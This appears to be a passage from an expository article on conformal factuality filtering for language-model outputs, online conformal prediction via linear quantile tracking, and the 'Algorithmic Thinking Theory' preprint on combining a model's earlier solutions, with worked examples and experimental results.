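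Exchangeability fails if developers calibrate the filter on one model and use it on another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer open models, which received a relevant reference text with each question. The researchers filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, after calibrating on either Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers or 50 examples from Qwen3-4B itself. With the GPT-4 data, correctness could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall on MATH was large. Developers who replace the underlying model will therefore probably need to label new examples, as with the rejector in Mohri's abstention paper.

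Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and correctness dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the calibration data brought correctness back to the target but left many more answers empty. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims about as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

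Mohri and Hashimoto had named changing data as a limitation too, and Mohri's 2025 paper with Duchi deals with data that arrive in sequence.

### Reaching the target by saying little

Because an empty answer counts as correct, a filter can meet a strict target while giving most users nothing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how often this happens in systems that search for documents several times, each search building on the last. The study used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three datasets.

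Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and dataset. With a target of 95%, filtering raised this to 96% to 97%. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any content left.

The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Its overall rate was 96%, but fewer than one answer in ten had any content, and only 72% of the answers with content were fully supported. A user who received a non-empty answer therefore had much less assurance than the 95% target suggests. The guarantee still holds because it averages over all answers, including the empty ones.

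The size of the calibration set made this worse. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time, so for a 95% target the formula selects the largest of the 30 values. A single false claim with a very high score could therefore set the threshold for every answer. At a 90% target, where the formula selects the 28th smallest value, between 32% and 78% of answers had some content. The same model wrote the answers and judged whether the evidence supported them, so the rates depend on the accuracy of its judgements.

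### Claims that depend on one another

The filter scores and deletes each claim separately. This works for a biography, where a birth date and an occupation are mostly unrelated, but deleting one step of a proof can leave later steps without support. In 2025, Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called *coherent factuality*. Their method builds a graph of which claims follow from which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

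In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) selected among whole answers instead of editing them. Their method generates 20 complete answers to a question and multiplies together the scores of the claims in each. Five claims that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.77, but if one of them scores 0.5 instead, the product falls to 0.41. The method discards answers whose product is below a calibrated threshold, then either picks one of the rest at random or abstains. In the experiments, the chance of abstaining was 10% if all 20 answers passed, about 53% if two passed and 100% if none did.

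The researchers compared this method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using answers from Llama-3.3-70B and labels from GPT-5.4. Both methods met their targets. On 500 MATH problems, the filter left a great many solutions incomplete once the target reached about 60%. The new method produced complete solutions more often at high targets, and when it answered, its solutions were more likely to be complete as the target rose.

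The filter did better on biographies of 682 people. GPT-5.4, which also rated the answers' usefulness, gave the filter's output higher ratings on average because it rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. Emmenegger and colleagues cautioned that human readers might not share that preference. The biographies their method returned were also slightly more likely than the filter's to contain a false claim.

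## Time-series guarantees and research at Google, from 2025

Conformal factuality relies on exchangeability, which data that arrive over time usually lack. *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*, published at ICML in July 2025, presents a method for constructing prediction sets for such data. Mohri wrote the paper with Felipe Areces, Hashimoto and Duchi, and he and Areces are marked as equal contributors. Areces is a PhD student in electrical engineering at Stanford and, like Mohri, belongs to Duchi's group.

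### Thresholds that follow recent errors

Suppose a grid operator forecasts electricity demand every five minutes and wants a range around each forecast that contains the true demand 90% of the time. The score is the size of the forecast's error, and the range extends by the threshold on either side of the forecast. During a cold spell the forecasts may be too low for hours, so large errors come in runs. The errors aren't exchangeable, because shuffling them would break up the runs. A threshold based on a mild month would be too small for most of the cold spell.

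In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference*, which keeps adjusting the sets as data arrive. A common version changes the threshold $q_t$ after each observation:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=10$, the threshold rises by 9 after a miss and falls by 1 after a success. It holds steady overall when one set in ten misses.

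This rule ignores how large the recent errors were. In Areces and colleagues' main algorithm, *linear quantile tracking*, the threshold is a weighted sum of the last $p$ errors plus a constant:

$$q_t=a_1S_{t-1}+\dots+a_pS_{t-p}+c.$$

After each observation, the algorithm adjusts the weights and the constant by gradient descent on the *quantile loss*. For a 90% target, this loss is 0.9 times the gap between the threshold and the error when the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times the gap when it is too high. The expected loss is lowest at the threshold that the error stays below 90% of the time. The constant changes by $\eta(e_t-\alpha)$, as in the older rule, and each weight changes by that amount times the past error it multiplies.

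For example, with $p=1$, a weight of 0.8, a constant of 4 and a last error of 10, the threshold is 12. If the next error is 15, the set misses the true value. With $\eta=0.01$, the weight then rises to 0.89 and the constant to 4.009, so the next threshold is about 17.4. Most of that increase comes from the larger last error, since the old weight and constant would have given 16.

### Two guarantees and a conflict between them

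The first guarantee is that average coverage approaches the target over time on any data with bounded errors, even data chosen by an adversary. The reasoning is simplest for the older rule, where the threshold's total change equals $\eta$ times the difference between the actual and target numbers of misses. The threshold can't drift far, because it falls once it is above the largest possible error, where every set succeeds, and rises once it is below zero, where every set misses. The difference between actual and target misses therefore stays bounded too.

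*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) gives the bound as $(B+\eta)/\eta$, where $B$ is the largest possible error. If $B$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 1, the number of misses in 10,000 forecasts is within 101 of the intended 1,000, so coverage is between about 89% and 91%. Areces and colleagues proved a similar result for their more flexible thresholds.

A long-run average is a poor guide to any single forecast. An operator could reach exactly 90% without using the data, by giving an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) raise this objection to long-run coverage in general.

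Areces and colleagues' second guarantee is that, given everything observed so far, the probability that the next set contains the true value converges to the target. This requires the relevant quantile of the next error to be a linear function of past data, as in an autoregressive process, where each error is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus independent noise. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace, and the errors must satisfy some technical conditions. The guarantee is still marginal over the inputs that could occur at that time.

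If the quantile isn't linear but the data settle into a stable long-run pattern, the algorithm converges to the best linear threshold. Coverage at a given time may then stay above or below 90%.

The two guarantees are strongest at different learning rates. A constant rate gives the tightest bound on long-run coverage, but the threshold keeps jumping, so the second guarantee fails. A rate proportional to $1/t$ gives the fastest convergence but makes the long-run bound useless. Rates in between give weaker versions of both guarantees.

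Gui and colleagues proved that some of this conflict is unavoidable, even when the data are independent and identically distributed. If every set had exactly a 90% chance of success, the number of misses in 10,000 forecasts would still have a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that has to keep the count much closer than that to the expected 1,000 must sometimes use the wrong threshold on purpose. Looser limits, which shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, don't worsen the rate of convergence. For these limits, Gui and colleagues use ordinary conformal prediction and override it only when the count is about to break the limit. They also showed that the older threshold rule, a special case of Areces and colleagues' framework, gives up more than it has to when its learning rate decays.

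### Tests on stocks, temperatures and electricity

Areces and colleagues tested their algorithms on 18 datasets with a 90% target. Sixteen came from applying four forecasting models to three stocks and to daily temperatures in Delhi. The other two covered electricity demand in New South Wales and in Texas. The researchers tuned their algorithms on earlier data but the competing methods on the test data, which gave those methods an advantage.

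The table compares linear quantile tracking, with a fixed learning rate, with the best competing result in each column. Lower numbers are better.

| Data (forecasting model) | Set size, new method | Set size, best competitor | Quantile loss, new method | Quantile loss, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (autoregressive) | 0.853 | 0.812 | 0.091 | 0.088 |
| Microsoft (Theta) | 2.048 | 1.922 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
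| Microsoft (Prophet) | 2.718 | 2.934 | 0.104 | 0.134 |
| Microsoft (Transformer) | 5.947 | 6.104 | 0.115 | 0.148 |
| New South Wales electricity | 0.160 | 0.201 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Texas electricity | 691.5 | 778.8 | 29.1 | 42.3 |

The method did best where consecutive errors were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.95 for Microsoft with the Prophet model and 0.94 for Texas. It was only 0.19 for Microsoft with the autoregressive model, where the method did slightly worse than the best competitor.

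Areces and colleagues pointed out that predictable errors often indicate a poor forecasting model, because a good model's errors are mostly noise. A better model may therefore help more than a better threshold. On the Microsoft data, switching from Prophet to the autoregressive model made the new method's sets 69% smaller. With Prophet, the method's sets were only 7% smaller than the best competitor's.

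The researchers *pre-registered* the Texas test by publishing their design and settings before the data existed, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. The test used about 5,000 forecasts for the state's main grid, made between 18 December 2024 and 4 January 2025. The sets were 11% smaller than the best competitor's, and the quantile loss was 31% lower. Absolute loss, the average distance between the threshold and the actual error, also improved by more than 30%.

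All 78 pre-registered hypothesis tests, which compared the new method with each competitor on several loss functions, were significant at the 5% level. This is strong evidence that the method worked better on this grid in this period. But the tests all used the same 18 days, so they shouldn't count as 78 separate confirmations.

The tests provide less evidence about the second guarantee, which doesn't cover the fixed learning rate used in the hypothesis tests. A version with a decaying rate did almost as well in Texas, with an average set size of 691.4.

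The method took 0.18 seconds to process the 45,312 New South Wales measurements, compared with 0.05 seconds for the older threshold rule and at least 3.9 seconds for competing methods that also forecast the errors. Areces and colleagues released their algorithms as a Python package, conformalopt.

### Related methods from 2026

In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) mainly aim to remove the need to choose a learning rate. Their method, UP-OCP, has no learning rate. It treats each hit or miss as the outcome of a bet and sets the threshold from the winnings so far. They criticised Areces and colleagues' approach because a faster-decaying rate improves efficiency but weakens the long-run guarantee.

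Liu and colleagues described their efficiency result as more general, and it applies to many algorithms. However, it assumes independent errors from a single distribution and concerns the average threshold over time, whereas Areces and colleagues' result covers dependent errors and the latest threshold. Liu and colleagues didn't include linear quantile tracking among the baselines in their experiments, so it is unclear which method is better in practice.

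*Online Conformal Prediction* (Ochoa Rivera and Tewari, 2026) extends the optimization approach to several coverage levels at once. If the 80% and 90% levels are tracked separately, the 90% range can be narrower than the 80% range. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari prevent this by updating the thresholds together and keeping them in order. They cite Areces and colleagues' work but didn't test their method against it.

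Liang and colleagues developed an algorithm that detects when the data shift and discards earlier calibration examples. They assume independent observations whose distribution may change. Areces and colleagues' second guarantee instead allows dependent observations but requires the same linear rule to hold throughout.

Some users may need a limit on misses at every moment. In *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, Mingrui Liu (2026) calculated how much larger the prediction sets must be if misses may never exceed, say, 10% of the forecasts so far. Under that limit, the first nine sets must include every possible value. Even someone who knows the exact distribution of the errors must use larger sets to meet such a limit.

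### *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* and the period at Google

Mohri's work at Google led to *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, a December 2025 preprint about improving a language model's answers by showing the model its earlier attempts. His coauthors were MohammadHossein Bateni, Vincent Cohen-Addad and Silvio Lattanzi at Google, Yuzhou Gu at NYU, and Simon Meierhans, who was at ETH Zurich with a Google PhD fellowship. The paper lists its authors alphabetically.

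Web searches turned up no job title or dates for Mohri's position at Google, no 2026 paper by Mohri, and no later change of position.

Bateni and colleagues start their preprint from a 2025 study by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who tested leading models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Choosing the best of 32 attempts gave an accuracy of only 32% to 38%, but a procedure that repeatedly checked and refined solutions solved five of the six problems. Models can apparently combine ideas from flawed attempts, and Bateni and colleagues wanted a theory of how best to use this ability.

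They treat the language model as a random oracle that receives some number of earlier solutions, called the context, and produces a new one, which is either right or wrong. In their main class of models, the *decaying models*, the chance of success with $k$ solutions in the context is $f(k)$ if at least one is correct and $g(k)$ if none is. A correct solution helps, but both chances typically fall as the context grows. The procedure that chooses the context has no information about which solutions are correct.

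The preprint analyses three such procedures:

- The *branching algorithm* generates independent solutions, combines them in groups to produce new ones, and repeats this level by level. It never uses a solution twice, so the number of calls to the model grows exponentially with the number of levels.
- The *genetic algorithm* keeps a limited population at each level and draws from it at random, so it can reuse solutions and needs fewer calls.
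- The *random sampling algorithm* draws each context from all the solutions generated so far.

The main result is an upper limit on the success of any procedure, however many calls it makes. For each context size $k$, take the largest solution between 0 and 1 of

$$x=f(k)-(1-x)^k\,\bigl(f(k)-g(k)\bigr).$$

The limit is the highest of these values over all context sizes. The branching algorithm can get as close to it as desired if the model has some chance of succeeding with no context. The other two can also approach it with a suitable context size, although the proof for random sampling requires the model to have some chance of succeeding when every solution in the context is wrong.

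Branching does so well because its solutions are independent. Solutions that share an ancestor tend to be right or wrong together, which makes it more likely that every solution in a context is wrong.

### A worked example

In the *uniform model*, the simplest case, the chance of success is $q$ if the context contains a correct solution and $p$ otherwise, and a context can hold at most $k$ solutions. Suppose $p=0.1$, $q=0.6$ and $k=2$. A first attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Two independent first attempts are both wrong with probability $0.9^2=0.81$, so a solution based on them succeeds with probability

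$$0.6-0.5\times0.81=0.195.$$

Combining two solutions of that quality gives 0.276, and the next level gives 0.338. The sequence tends to $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.447, which no procedure can exceed under these assumptions. Reaching 0.440 takes eight levels and 511 calls.

A simpler procedure would always show the model its two most recent solutions. This procedure's success rate approaches only 0.333, because a run of wrong answers tends to continue.

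If the context could hold five solutions, the limit would rise to about 0.594, close to the maximum of 0.6. The uniform model does not penalize longer contexts up to its maximum size, so filling the context is always best. Bateni and colleagues therefore also studied models in which the benefit decays. In one, a context of $k$ solutions with at least one correct succeeds with probability $q^{k-1}$, and a context with none correct always fails. Combining two solutions at a time is then best whenever combining helps at all, and the limit is $2-1/q$ or the success rate of a first attempt, whichever is higher. With $q=0.9$, $2-1/q$ is about 0.889, but combining solutions does not help when $q$ is 0.5 or less.

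### Experiments with Gemini

Bateni and colleagues checked their assumptions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on the 30 questions of that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. They ran the model 780 times on each question, then chose two questions that it usually got wrong but occasionally got right.

In one experiment, they showed the model one correct solution with 0 to 12 wrong ones. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong solutions grew, which supports the decaying models. In another, they showed it five solutions and varied how many were correct. They weighted the results by how often each mixture would occur naturally, and estimated that showing the model five of its own attempts improved accuracy by about 40% on these two questions.

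This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each configuration had only 30 runs, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The experiments also covered only one round of combining solutions, while the theory is mostly about many rounds.

The theory leaves out partial progress. A proof with one small gap counts as wrong, just as a nonsensical one does, and two incomplete proofs can't supply each other's missing steps. Bateni and colleagues called this a significant drawback for the hardest questions, where a model may never produce a fully correct solution to build on. They suggested scoring solutions more finely and measuring how well they complement one another.
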